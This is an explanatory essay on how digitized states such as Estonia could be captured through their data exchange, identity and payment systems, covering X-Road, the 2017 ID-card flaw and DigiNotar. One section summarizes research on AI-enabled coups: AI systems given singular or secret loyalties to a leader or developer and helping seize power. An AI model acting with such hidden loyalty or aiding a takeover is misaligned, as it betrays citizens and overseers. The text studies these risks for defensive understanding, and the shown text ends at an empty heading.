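# Highly Digitized Governments and the Risk of AI-Enabled Seizure of State Functions

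## What seizing a state through its computers would mean

A digital state is a government whose records, decisions and payments depend on linked computer systems. Estonia is the usual example. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (2025), a paper on the use of AI in government, reports Estonia's claim to have delivered all of its government services digitally as of December 2024. Historians, engineers and officials disagree about how this dependence affects a state's security. Some think anyone who gets into a few central systems could govern through them, while others think a state with good backups and signed records is harder to capture than one that keeps its files in a single building. Seizing state functions means gaining unauthorized or unlawful control over what a government does, not only access to its data. AI is relevant both as a tool for breaking into government systems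 and as a possible replacement for the officials who now run them.

### The layers behind a pension payment

A retired teacher's monthly state pension depends on her date of birth, her years of contributions, and whether she is still alive. Each of these facts is stored in a base register, the state's authoritative record of one subject, such as people, land or companies. If somebody marks her as dead in the population register, her pension stops, even though nobody has changed the pension system itself.

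The pension agency does not keep the population register, so its software fetches the record through a data exchange layer, the shared software and rules by which separate government databases query each other. Estonia's is called X-Road, and Finland, Iceland and the Faroe Islands have adopted it too. *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (2026) explains that Estonia has no central database that holds everything. Each institution creates and maintains its own data, and opens it to others through X-Road where it has grounds to. According to *Trustworthy Cross-Border Interoperable Identity System for Developing Countries* (2023), every member organization connects through a security server, which signs the messages, sends them over an encrypted channel on which both ends prove who they are, and controls which organizations may obtain which data. Each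 end proves its identity with a certificate from a certificate authority, a body that vouches by digital signature that a key belongs to a given person or system.

The teacher needs a way to prove who she is when she applies. In Estonia she would use an identity card with two codes, one to log in and one to sign documents (*Comparative Analysis of Technical and Legal Frameworks*, 2023). The clerk who corrects her file needs an official identity as well. A program called the application contains the pension rules and calculates what she is due, and the payment system then sends the money. Payment can be very concentrated. In the United States two Treasury systems control federal payments worth more than a fifth of the economy, according to WIRED reporting quoted in *The That Funny Feeling Coup*, an issue of the newsletter Today in Tabs. All of these systems run on hosting, meaning data centers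 and cloud accounts. Estonia keeps some of its hosting abroad in data embassies, which are servers that it still controls and that a treaty protects. The first is in Luxembourg.

An intruder can do harm at any of these layers, but the kind of harm depends on the layer. Someone who controls the hosting can stop every pension payment in the country but may still be unable to forge a valid signature. Control of the identity system lets an intruder approve claims in other people's names without access to the servers that store those claims.

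### Coup, disruption and command

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by a group, and a self-coup is one by leaders already in office. Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research institute Forethought, described how each works in Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* on the podcast AXRP. A military coup is abrupt. Senior officers send troops to important buildings and announce a new government. A self-coup, which Davidson calls an executive coup, is slower. A head of state fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to concentrate power, and there may be no single day on which the old constitution ended. His example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

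Military coups can succeed with very few soldiers. In 1967, sixty troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, 2025). Drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, Davidson told Filan that this is possible because nobody in an army wants to end up fighting on the losing side. The plotters therefore have to convince every unit that the coup has already won, which is why they capture the radio station. A tenth of the army can prevail over a majority that dislikes them, as long as the members of that majority do not know what the others think.

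If Singh is right, a government data center is roughly as useful to plotters as the radio station was, and helps them to the extent that holding it changes what other people do. A group that holds the servers has caused an emergency, but it does not rule the state if the army, the banks and the clerks ignore its instructions.

Disruption means stopping or corrupting a government system without being able to govern through it. Command means issuing instructions through state systems and having people and machines carry them out without anyone reversing them. If attackers encrypt the pension database and no one gets paid, that is disruption, even if it affects a million people. If they only copy the database, they have committed a serious theft but control nothing. But suppose a group removes its opponents from the pension roll and the banks process the reduced payments. If a court orders the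 names restored and they are still missing the next month, the group has command of the pension system, though not yet of the police. Getting from access to command depends largely on people who never log in to the system.

Disruption can nonetheless help someone who wants command. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, a head of state secretly mounts a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. The attack gives him a pretext for invoking those powers, but no control over any system he did not already control.

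### Outsiders, insiders and suppliers

An outsider, such as a foreign intelligence service or a criminal gang, starts with no access rights to the system and has to steal them or find a flaw. Most of what people call cybersecurity is meant to stop outsiders.

An insider already has lawful access. The insider may be a database administrator with privileged access, meaning the right to change a system, its users or its logs, or a minister who can order the administrator to act. The best-known recent example is from the US Treasury. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the new Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, reportedly gave access to representatives of DOGE, the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk, on the evening of January 31, 2025. WIRED, as quoted by Today in Tabs, reported that one team member could change code on the two payment systems as well as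 read it. That claim deserves some caution because it rests on two anonymous sources, but on either account the team did not have to break in.

The supplier builds or runs the systems for the state. Estonia contracts private companies for parts of its digital identity infrastructure, and *Comparative Analysis of Technical and Legal Frameworks* warns that this puts a layer between the public authorities and the service, which can keep them from overseeing it properly. *Failures of public key infrastructure* (2024), a survey of five decades of problems with digital certificates, says Estonia put a commercial entity in control of critical infrastructure and left itself few opportunities to change the system.

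Real cases can mix these roles, since an outsider may well get in with a supplier's stolen password. The distinction still matters because a defense that works against one actor can be useless against another, as a firewall is against a minister who can have it switched off.

### The exposure claim and the resilience claim

The exposure claim is that control of a few systems gives control of the state. The historian Timothy Snyder (2025) made the strongest version of this claim during the DOGE episode. In an essay excerpted in *Timothy Snyder: Of Course It's a Coup*, he wrote that the center of power in older coups was a physical place, and occupying it was a claim to control. He argued that the center of power is now the government's computers. If Musk controlled them, he argued, elected Republicans would be as helpless as Democrats, and even the president could do little without those computers.

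A Lawfare article argued more narrowly that the United States had spent two decades using choke points in the world's payment and information systems against foreign adversaries, and that DOGE was now doing something very similar with the government's own infrastructure, bypassing the political structures meant to restrain the executive. But the article said this had "not been a coup so much as a takeover bid," which other parts of the administration assisted and the Republicans controlling Congress tacitly accepted.

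That qualification considerably weakens Snyder's version. If the access depended on a cabinet secretary's consent and the legislature's silence, then politicians had granted the power and could in principle take it back, so access alone did not make them helpless. It is still worrying that someone who can alter payments directly can act faster than a legislature or a court can respond, and an agency may go weeks without money before either does. This can happen in a country without anything like X-Road, since access to two payment systems was enough in this case.

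*Failures of public key infrastructure* contains the most direct criticism of Estonia's system. The country stores its data in more than 360 databases linked by X-Road, which the survey describes as a single point of failure whose loss would stop all transfer of government data. That would cause disruption on a national scale, but it would not let an attacker issue even one valid order, so the criticism supports only part of the exposure claim.

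The opposing argument is that digital states are more resilient because they detect tampering, replicate their records and recover from damage better than paper ones. X-Road combines a digital signature with a timestamp, so nobody can later dispute the data it delivered, according to *Trustworthy Cross-Border Interoperable Identity System for Developing Countries*. A swapped sheet in a paper file carries no such evidence. Digital records are also faster to copy than a national paper archive, which takes years. Estonia's data embassies hold backups and, according to *Comparative Analysis of Technical and Legal Frameworks*, can run all of the country's online services.

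The evidence on recovery comes from the war in Ukraine. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine kept government services available on its Diia platform by moving it to distributed cloud servers with the help of American providers. Chatham House, the British foreign policy institute, counts this as a success but adds that dependence on foreign cloud and security companies raises difficult questions.

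Some of the advocates have a stake in the answer because they sell or run the systems they write about, though they also know those systems better than most critics do. In *Government Resilience in the Digital Age*, McBride and Raieste (2024) argue for states that can deliver services from anywhere. Oxford's repository lists the paper's publisher as Nortal, a company that supplies governments with IT. Nortal staff wrote a successor, *National cyber resilience in the age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026), with the head of Estonia's cyber security center and other officials.

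The larger problem with the resilience claim is that its evidence concerns loss and forgery. Checking signatures can reveal an order forged without a valid key, but not an unlawful order that an official signed with his own key, because the log will show it as correctly signed. A backup in Luxembourg also preserves unlawful changes, unless somebody notices them and goes back to an older copy. Diia survived an enemy outside the system, which gives little information about how it would fare against someone who took over the ministry that runs it. The exposure claim is mostly about that second kind of enemy, so both claims could be true of the same country.

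### What AI-enabled coups would require

Neither claim needs AI. The most detailed account of what AI would add is the 2025 report by Davidson and colleagues. They use the term "AI-enabled coup", without formally defining it, for a small group, or even one person, using advanced AI to seize power over a state, whether democratic or autocratic. They consider leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely to try. They start from the premise that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could remove that dependence, and they name three risk factors.

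An AI workforce has singular loyalty when it obeys one person or a small group over the law. The report describes a scenario in which a popular president deploys AI throughout the executive branch, instructs it to put presidential directives first and make only minimal legal checks, and no longer faces the officials who might have objected.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent principal. The authors think an executive at an AI company is the person most likely to insert one, because each generation of AI systems could help build the same loyalty into the next, until governments and armies were using systems that had it. They concede that the deception researchers have so far trained into models is basic and easy to detect.

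Exclusive access means that only a few people control AI with superhuman ability in fields such as cyber offense, strategy, persuasion or weapons design. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, warns that developers use their best systems internally before anyone else sees them, and that power could build up inside these companies undetected until it disrupted democratic institutions. Exclusive access would also make the two loyalty problems worse, since whoever had the strongest AI could hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker tools.

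According to Davidson and colleagues, all three factors depend on AI "much more advanced" than what existed in April 2025. The two kinds of loyalty also require governments or militaries to deploy such systems. The first condition has since become less reassuring. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic developed and withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, brings the exclusive-access risk closer by reducing the number of people needed to cause "targeted disruption." The post, written by a newcomer to the subject, does not test this claim. Even if the claim is right, Mythos would make it easier to disrupt a state, but taking command of one would remain about as hard as before.

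The 2025 report is about AI and institutions in general. It does not compare states by how much of their work runs on linked systems, so it does not show whether Estonia would be easier to seize than a country that still runs on paper. In one scenario that comes close to the question, most of an army relies on the same AI adviser, and a handful of officers hack it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and is already complete. Like the radio station in Singh's account, the hacked adviser is effective because so many people rely on one source. An army could come to depend on a single AI adviser even in a country that still keeps its land register on paper.

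## How government data is joined up: central databases and federated exchange

Governments can connect their databases by copying the data into a shared store, or by leaving each register with the agency that maintains it and letting other agencies query it. Estonia's X-Road uses the second arrangement, which engineers call federated. This gives the data some protection against capture, because an attacker has no single database to seize. But X-Road's members also share rules, keys, software and an operator, and anyone trying to govern through the system would be more interested in those than in the data.

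### One query from a police car

If an Estonian police officer stops a driver who has no papers and wants to look him up in the population register, she logs in to the police's own information system, which decides whether she may make the search. X-Road, the data exchange layer, takes no part in that decision. According to its published architecture (X-Road, 2015), it authenticates organizations, and each organization must authenticate its own staff.

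The police system passes the request, which includes the officer's identity, to the police's security server, which signs it and opens an encrypted connection to the population register's server. According to the security architecture of X-Road (2019), each server accepts the other's certificate only if an approved authority issued it, it matches the one registered centrally for that server, and its validity was recently confirmed. Under X-Road's *Message Transport Protocol*, the police's server makes its checks first and sends the request only if the register's server passes them.

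The register's server then applies its owner's access rule, a list of the organizations that may use each service. If the police are on the list, the request goes through, and the answer comes back signed with the register owner's key. Both servers log the messages and signatures, and no third party has access to them. By default, each server obtains a time-stamp for its new log entries once a minute, as NIIS's *How Is the Time-Stamping Service Used in X-Road* explains. (NIIS is the Nordic institute that develops the X-Road software.)

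This exchange gives the register strong evidence that the request came from the police. However, the register relies on the police to identify the officer who made the request, and it cannot verify that there was a driver. An intruder who controls the police system can put any officer's name in the request, and the signature will still be valid.

### What the members still share

X-Road's members keep their own data and logs and decide who gets access, but many of them share security servers. The National Audit Office's *Administration and reliability of X-Road* reports that in December 2020 the system had 200 public and 525 private members but only 164 security servers. Anyone who takes over a shared server may be able to send signed requests in the name of every organization that uses it.

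All the members also depend on a central server. It holds lists of the members, their security servers, and the certificate authorities and time-stamping services that every member must trust, along with settings such as how long a certificate check remains valid. X-Road's *Central Server Architecture* (2015) describes how the central server compiles this information into a set of files called the global configuration, then signs and publishes them for the security servers to download. A security server verifies the signature with a small file called the configuration anchor. According to X-Road's *Use Case Model for Global Configuration Distribution*, the operator delivers the anchor by a separate route, so an outsider cannot simply set up a false central server and wait for members to connect.

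No message between agencies passes through the central server, and one of X-Road's design goals is that no component should be a single point of failure. Even so, traffic stops if the shared services stay down long enough. With the default values in X-Road's *System Parameters*, the configuration expires ten minutes after the central server creates it, a certificate check expires after an hour, and a security server stops processing messages once time-stamping has failed for four hours. An operator can reduce the risk by lengthening these periods or keeping backup copies of the central server, but a longer period for certificate checks also gives a thief more time to use a stolen key after its revocation. On the default settings, X-Road can keep running through a failure of a few minutes but not one that lasts an afternoon, so the critics who call it a single point of failure are partly right.

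X-Road has a fairly good record on outages. The National Audit Office found that X-Road's central components had caused one significant interruption in three years. But it also found that the Information System Authority (RIA), which runs those components, had no continuity plan for X-Road and tested recovery only irregularly, without documenting the tests. RIA promised regular tests. The auditors thought replacing X-Road with non-electronic exchange would be practically impossible, or at least very costly.

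A more recent failure shows how much depends on one operator. *No Christmas peace in cyberspace in December* (RIA, 2026) reports that on December 17, 2025, a configuration error after a change at the data center disrupted X-tee, Estonia's installation of X-Road, along with the state portal and the national login service. RIA had set up an operations center six months earlier to monitor its services and respond to disruptions. Although Estonia keeps its registers separate, one error still disrupted all three services because RIA was responsible for all of them.

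A mistake at the center can stop traffic, but a dishonest administrator there could do more. The easiest abuse would be to cut somebody off, since the operator can block one member or one server without affecting the rest. Blocking is the right response to a hacked server, but it would work equally well against an audit office that had become inconvenient.

The administrator could also impersonate an agency, though this would take more effort. He could add his own certificate authority to the trusted list, issue himself a certificate in the name of the police, and register his server under that name. All the certificate checks would succeed because they depend on the configuration he controls, and any register that accepts queries from the police would accept his. He could similarly redirect queries meant for the population register to his own machine and send back false replies. A clerk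 could then see a living pensioner listed as dead, even though the entry in the real register was correct.

This is a deduction from the published checks, not an account of an attack that has happened. Such an attack would leave evidence in the deceived agencies' logs, in the form of messages signed under an unfamiliar authority, but someone would have to look at them. Since version 7.4.0, the central operator has been able to replace the key that signs the configuration without sending members a new anchor, according to NIIS's *X-Road v7.4.0 Release Notes*. This lets an honest operator recover from a stolen key much faster, but a hostile one can now change the key without involving the members' administrators, who lose one chance to notice the change.

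### Pooling the data instead

Singapore's Smart Nation programme, launched in 2014, makes one agency the "single source of truth" for each core kind of data, an approach similar to Estonia's base registers. Unlike in Estonia, bodies called Trusted Centres then collect data from the source agencies, combine it and supply it to other agencies, so an official who needs five kinds of data does not have to approach five owners. The Public Sector (Governance) Act 2018 lets a minister direct agencies to share data for purposes listed in the Act, and it makes unauthorized disclosure by an official a crime. This is probably quicker and simpler than negotiating with each owner, but it gives a Trusted Centre a collection of data that no single source agency has, and it moves part of the decision about access from the owner to a minister.

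In 2025 Estonia's government proposed a pooled data warehouse for the Financial Intelligence Unit (FIU), the agency that investigates money laundering. The FIU would mine data from 11 registers for suspicious patterns, according to *New law enables mass data warehouse use, raising privacy concerns* from the public broadcaster's ERR News. Analysts would see pseudonyms instead of names, and identifying anyone would require approval from two people, including the unit's data protection specialist. The bill's drafters rated the likelihood of leaks and wrong conclusions as "moderate". The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, passed the bill on June 19, but President Alar Karis refused to sign it on July 3, according to ERR News' *Riigikogu committees back changes to money laundering 'superdatabase law'*. He objected that it limited people's control over their own information too much and left those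 limits to the agency's discretion.

A break-in at one agency does less damage under the federated design. An intruder who takes over the police system on X-Road gets the police's files and can query every register that accepts police requests. That may be a lot of data, but he can get it only through the services each register's owner offers, and each owner has a signed record of his requests on a machine he does not control. In the FIU's warehouse, he would find data from 11 registers already in one place, and the agencies that supplied it would know about their transfers but have no log of his searches. The pseudonyms would hinder him unless he also obtained the means to reverse them. In Singapore, the damage would depend on where he got in, because a Trusted Centre holds the combined data while an ordinary agency holds only what it has collected or received.

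The comparison is less one-sided if the administrator is hostile. A warehouse's administrator can read the data without forging a certificate, because he already has the copies and perhaps the search logs. X-Road's central administrator has to tamper with a configuration that every member downloads. The warehouse is clearly more useful for surveillance. But it is a copy made for analysis, so changing an entry would not alter who owns a house or draws a pension, although it could put an innocent person under suspicion. Officials act on the answers they receive through X-Road, so someone who wanted to control their decisions might get further with X-Road's central server than with the warehouse, even though the server holds no personal files.

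### Officials who already have access

The best test of federation so far is government agencies' own use of Estonia's Enforcement Register, a channel through which authorities query bank accounts and place attachments on the money in them. The banks hold the account data in their own systems, so it was about as dispersed as it could be. The Chancellor of Justice (2026), an independent official who checks laws and public bodies against the constitution, examined the channel's use and found that agencies had made tens of thousands of queries to banks between January 1, 2024 and February 28, 2025. The register had no statute, the laws granting access were too vague to provide a clear legal basis for obtaining account statements, and there was no external control over its use.

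According to Baltic News' *Justice chancellor*, every agency with rights in the two older systems automatically received access to the register that replaced them. Nobody seems to have decided that these agencies should have access on these terms.

Under X-Road's rules a data owner can refuse a request, but that right does little for owners who believe the law obliges them to answer. In this case only the bank LHV is known to have refused. It withheld account statements from the FIU and took the FIU to court. In March 2026 ERR News' *Court* reported that an administrative court had ruled in the bank's favor. The FIU planned to appeal. LHV's head of compliance control said that, to his knowledge, the other banks had kept supplying the data.

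The finance minister, Jürgen Ligi, rejected the suggestion of abuse. He told ERR that the agencies had never queried accounts without limit or purpose and had asked only in justified cases. His denial is compatible with the Chancellor's findings, since she objected to missing rules and oversight, not to private spying. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, suspended access for the FIU and the tax authority in the summer of 2025. The FIU's head, Matis Mäeker, said his unit could then no longer answer some foreign partners' questions, and described a fraud in which stolen money had reached accounts at 14 credit institutions by the day after its transfer abroad (ERR News' *Financial Intelligence Unit awaits restoration of powers by Riigikogu*).

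The National Audit Office had found a milder form of the same weakness on X-Road a few years earlier. Some authorities opened their data to others without an agreement on its use, and few of those with agreements checked whether the other party followed them. None of the audited authorities checked the security of the private companies they gave access to.

### Who reads the logs

An access log deters misuse only if it is complete, it is preserved, and someone with no stake in the queries reads it. On X-Road, completeness depends on configuration. A security server logs whole messages by default, but an administrator can reduce this to metadata, which nobody can verify afterwards or use as evidence, or turn logging off altogether (NIIS's *Message Logging in X-Road 7*). The server also deletes archived records from its database after thirty days by default, and the administrator is responsible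 for moving the archive files to long-term storage. Keeping a log at each end protects against one dishonest party, because the police cannot erase the population register's copy, but it protects much less against a government that can give orders to both.

Logs have exposed small abuses. In 2020 Estonia's data protection authority fined a police officer 48 euros for using a police database for private research, the lowest of the eight Estonian fines listed in Enforcement Tracker's *Police Officer*. People who checked the history of queries about themselves also found lookups they could not explain, including some by doctors they had not visited. According to ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale*, this happened because the system automatically displayed a patient's close relatives and their identity codes when a doctor opened the patient's record.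 The histories therefore revealed a breach of the law, but the automatic queries in them must also make it harder for a citizen to spot a malicious query by an official.

In the banking case, the logs were read late. LHV says the FIU unlawfully obtained its clients' statements 1,289 times between January 2020 and July 2025. That figure calls for some caution because the bank is claiming 247 million euros from the FIU (Baltic News' *LHV demanding damages of €247 million from FIU over banking data access*). If the count is roughly right, the queries were traceable for years before an outside body objected to them.

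Estonia's remedy is a "data tracker" that shows people who has looked at their bank data. Parliament required investigative agencies to connect to it as a condition of using the Enforcement Register. The Police and Border Guard Board and the Internal Security Service missed the deadline of October 1, 2026, and the justice ministry suspended their access (ERR News' *Ministry cuts police and ISS access to bank data register over tracker*). Ministries rarely shut the police and the security service out of a database for failing to be transparent, and this case is good evidence that an outside check can work. But a minister could use the same power to stop an investigation into his own accounts.

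Ülle Madise, the Chancellor who brought the case, considers dispersed data insufficient on its own. In her annual report, she wrote that the familiar claim that "an honest person has nothing to fear" holds only while the registers stay decentralized, the rule of law protects everyone's freedom, and all who wield power obey the law and are subject to oversight of whether they do. X-Road's design can help keep the registers decentralized, but a parliamentary majority can change the other two conditions without altering the technology.

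The law that restores the FIU's access shows how much latitude drafters have. The FIU will have to document the need and legal basis for each request, and the Data Protection Inspectorate will check its queries regularly. However, under the bill as the Riigikogu described it at first reading, the FIU does not have to notify a person of a request for an account statement until five years have passed, or longer if the grounds for secrecy remain. One opposition member warned that officials could postpone the notice repeatedly. Parliament has since passed the law, according to ERR's *Riigikogu kiitis heaks muudatused, millega RAB peaks tagasi saama kaotatud õigused*. Madise, who had meanwhile become president, then had to decide whether to sign it or send it back.

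## National digital identity and the power to sign, admit and revoke

X-Road's members in Estonia mostly identify people by their national digital identity, which people also use to log in to their bank, sign contracts and vote online. Whoever controls the identity system therefore has some control over who can deal with the state and whose orders its computers accept as genuine.

### From enrolment to revocation

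A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys, a private key that the owner keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a pension application, the retired teacher puts her identity card in a reader and types a PIN. Her computer reduces the document to a short string of digits, and the chip on the card uses her private key to turn that string into a signature. The pension agency uses her public key to check that the signature fits the document. If anyone has changed a single figure, the check fails. The agency relies on a certificate from a certificate authority to confirm that the public key is hers. A valid signature shows that somebody used her key, but not that she was willing or even present.

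According to RIA's *Estonian electronic identity ecosystem* (2025), a digital identity in Estonia starts with an entry in the population register. The Police and Border Guard Board checks who the person is and registers a name and a national identification number. The number is public and gives no access by itself, unlike a US Social Security number, which works more like a password. The Board then issues an identity card, which is compulsory for resident citizens from the age of 15. The card has one key pair for logging in and another for signing, each unlocked by its own code. Under the terms of SK ID Solutions (2021), the private company that issues the card's certificates, holders accept the certificates by signing for the card.

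When the teacher logs in to a service, her card proves that it holds the login key, and the service can check with SK whether her certificate is still valid. A signature made with the other key has the legal force of a handwritten one. Mobile-ID and Smart-ID do the same jobs without an ID card. Mobile-ID keeps the private keys on a phone's SIM card, while Smart-ID splits them between the phone and a server and never combines the parts.

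A cardholder who loses her card can phone SK to have its certificates deactivated, either by a reversible suspension or by permanent revocation. Either measure covers both certificates, so she loses the ability to sign and the ability to log in together. The state decides whether to issue, suspend or revoke the identity document itself, and the Identity Documents Act, as published in Riigi Teataja, the state gazette, forbids it to delegate those decisions to a contractor.

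Someone could abuse this system by stealing a person's key and impersonating her. Someone who controlled a certificate authority or an enrolment office could create false identities, either by certifying his own key in a real minister's name or by registering a person who does not exist. He could also exclude people by revoking their certificates.

A stolen signing key would help a usurper if its owner had authority. An order forged with a minister's key might take effect before she heard of it, but she could then revoke the key and disown the order. Invented citizens hold no office, so they would be more useful for benefit fraud or false votes than for giving orders. Control of a certificate authority would help the usurper much more, because he could replace each exposed forgery with a new one. He could also gain a great deal by revoking the certificates of a few hundred chosen people,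 provided he already held office and could stop anyone from reversing it, but revoking everyone's at once would cause chaos and leave him with no means of governing.

### The 2017 card flaw

On August 30, 2017, a member of an international team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic told Estonia that its identity cards had a serious flaw, which lay in chips made by Infineon. The cards used RSA, in which the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. RSA is secure only if nobody can work out the primes from the product. Infineon's software chose primes of the form k·M + (65537^a mod M), where M is a fixed public number, and this left far fewer candidates than a random choice would. An attacker with enough computing power could calculate the private key from the public one without touching the card.

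Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet* reports that Estonia's RIA had received an earlier notice that Austria had voided certificates because of what turned out to be the same problem, but initially decided that it did not concern the Estonian card. A representative of Gemalto, which made the cards, claimed to have told Estonia about the flaw in June. The agencies replied that the information had been very vague.

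RIA's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) puts the number of affected cards at around 800,000, in a country of 1.3 million people. Vaba Eesti Sõna, an Estonian-American newspaper, gave an early count of nearly 750,000. The figure of 760,000, which is also cited, is the number of cards whose certificates the police eventually suspended.

At first the authorities kept the cards working. The police closed the public database of public keys, and the election committee kept online voting for the October local elections, according to the e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organization that advises on digital government. Closing the database would have hindered a mass attack more than a targeted one, because anyone who had received a signed document from the victim probably already had the victim's public key. In RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*, a police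 official said the researchers' published summary gave no reason to suspend or revoke certificates. Vaba Eesti Sõna also reported the legal argument that a theoretical risk was not sufficient grounds for revoking every affected certificate, but that cracking an actual card would be.

The researchers made the flaw public on October 30, and on November 3 the head of the police suspended the certificates. No one knew of any stolen identity. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas, quoted in ITPro's *Ex-Estonian president*, said the police and RIA now considered the threat real.

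The cost of an attack helps to explain the decision. Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017) reported an estimate by researchers Bernstein and Lange that fast graphics cards could bring the average cost of breaking one key down to $2,000 in energy. At that price, breaking one key on each of the 760,000 cards would have cost about $1.5 billion, but breaking the signing keys of a hundred senior officials would have cost $200,000. The flaw therefore made it fairly cheap to impersonate the people whose signatures carry authority, though not the whole population.

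The existing cards could be repaired because their chip also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, a method the flaw did not affect. RIA, SK and Estonian IT companies wrote software that replaced the old certificates with ones based on this method. Cardholders could install it at home with a card reader or go to a police office. According to Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, the engineers settled on the idea quickly, mainly for lack of alternatives, and spent most of their time on development and testing.

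The police began issuing cards with the new certificates on October 25, eight weeks after the warning, and tests of the remote update started the same day. ERR News' *Ratas* reported that about 180,000 people had updated their cards within a week of the suspension, some 144,500 of them remotely. The total reached 330,000 by December 8. Certificates that cardholders had not updated expired permanently on April 1, 2018, seven months after the warning. Many of the cards with expired certificates had probably never been used electronically, since RIA's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* reports that most people who used their card electronically renewed it.

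Estonia handled the eID vulnerability well, but it was also lucky. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) acknowledges that the damage would have been much worse if the card had not contained several cryptographic libraries.

### DigiNotar

The flaw in Estonia's cards threatened individual keys, whereas in the Netherlands an intruder took over an authority that vouched for keys. The authority, DigiNotar, was a private company that issued certificates for websites, legally binding signatures and the Dutch government's own systems. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the break-in for the security firm Fox-IT in *Black Tulip*. The intruder entered DigiNotar's public web servers on June 17, 2011, reached the protected part of the network on July 1, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. The investigators identified 531 false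 certificates but could not be sure they had found them all, because the intruder had controlled all eight certificate servers and DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same machines.

One of the forgeries was a certificate for Google. In August, somebody used it to get between Google and roughly 300,000 users, almost all of them in Iran, and probably intercepted their traffic. Google had no part in issuing the certificate, but browsers accepted it because they trusted DigiNotar to vouch for any website.

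DigiNotar's staff discovered false certificates on July 19, revoked the ones they knew about and did not tell the government. The Dutch authorities learned of the problem from their German counterparts on August 29, after a Gmail user in Iran had posted about a warning his Chrome browser displayed. Chrome detected the forgery because it made an extra check on Google's certificates, so a forged certificate for a Dutch ministry might have gone undetected for longer.

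The intruder had also controlled the server that issued government certificates and certificates for legally binding signatures. That server contained serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records. To forge a certificate there, the intruder also needed the signing key to be active. Staff activated the key with a smartcard, but DigiNotar had no record of when. Nobody could determine whether any government certificates had been forged.

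The Dutch state then took over the company's operations in less than a day. According to an official evaluation, Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, Fox-IT briefed officials at about two in the afternoon on Friday, September 2. Ministers met that evening, and in a conference call the board of DigiNotar's American owner, Vasco, agreed that the government would run the business. By ten on Saturday morning the state controlled operations. It wanted to keep the certificates manageable while users moved to other suppliers, and to stop browser makers from rejecting every Dutch government certificate, whoever had issued it.

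Revoking all the certificates at once was not realistic. In a letter to parliament, published as Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), ministers warned that doing so abruptly would probably seriously disrupt automatic traffic between computer systems. The government therefore left certificates in use after publicly declaring them unreliable. It also persuaded Microsoft to delay a software update for the Netherlands that would have blocked them. A foreign software company could thus, in practice, have cut off Dutch public services.

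DigiNotar's government and signature certificates stayed valid until September 28, by which time the company was bankrupt. Computable, a Dutch trade publication, reported that the government needed months to replace all the company's certificates, and that agencies had never planned for an untrustworthy certificate provider. *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, a review of the government's conduct, found that officials knew too little about how many government certificates were in use.

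The takeover was a sensible response, and the owner consented to it. But a government that wanted to forge signatures could use the same kind of control to issue false certificates. It would be much harder to stop than the intruder was, because no higher authority could step in.

### Shutting people out

The Estonian suspension was lawful and had a good reason, and it took effect overnight for more than half the population. The cards still worked as physical identification, as SEB's *Eight steps to renew ID-card certificates* (2017) explained to customers, but holders could not use them to log in to online banking or sign anything. Close to 5,000 services relied on the card, and RIA admits that for most of them, meeting in person and signing by hand were no longer an acceptable alternative. RIA recommends having more than one kind of digital identity, so that people can use Mobile-ID, for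 example, if the card fails.

A second credential offers less protection against an order targeting a person than against a faulty chip, because the identification number links all of a person's certificates and one order could cover them all. The law firm RASK says it represented e-residents (foreigners with an Estonian digital identity) whose certificates were suspended on grounds that were state secrets, and that the police restored the certificates as a result of the dispute. This is the firm's own account of a success, and it does not indicate how often such challenges fail. It does show that the police can exclude people for reasons they are not allowed to see, and that a challenge can work.

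In Singapore, one agency controls more of the digital identity system than any single body does in Estonia. The Government Technology Agency runs Singpass, which people use to log in to public services and sign documents, and it owns the company that issues the signing certificates. A separate body, the Immigration and Checkpoints Authority, issues the physical identity card, which someone without a working Singpass can still take to a service counter.

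The United Arab Emirates has a similar app, UAE Pass, which the federal digital regulator operates together with the governments of Abu Dhabi and Dubai. Registration requires an Emirates ID, the card that the federal identity authority issues. Most residents are foreigners whose card depends on their residence permit, so cancelling the permit can also lead to the loss of their digital identity. The card remains usable in person, but some agencies accept only UAE Pass for their online services.

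India's Aadhaar, a 12-digit number tied to fingerprints, iris scans and a photograph in a central database, is mainly a way of proving who someone is. The Unique Identification Authority of India issues the numbers and can deactivate them. To sign a document, a person passes an Aadhaar check, and a licensed certificate authority then issues a short-lived certificate. In 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed the government to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits but struck down the provision that let private companies demand it. The Aadhaar Act of 2016 requires agencies to offer people without a number another way to identify themselves. In practice, a person whose fingerprints the scanner rejects may depend on the official at the counter to offer an alternative.

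Of the four countries, India is probably where a hostile central administrator could do the most damage, because one database holds all the records used to recognize people. Those records include fingerprints, which cannot be replaced, unlike the keys on Estonia's cards, which can be replaced in a few minutes.

### The master key claim

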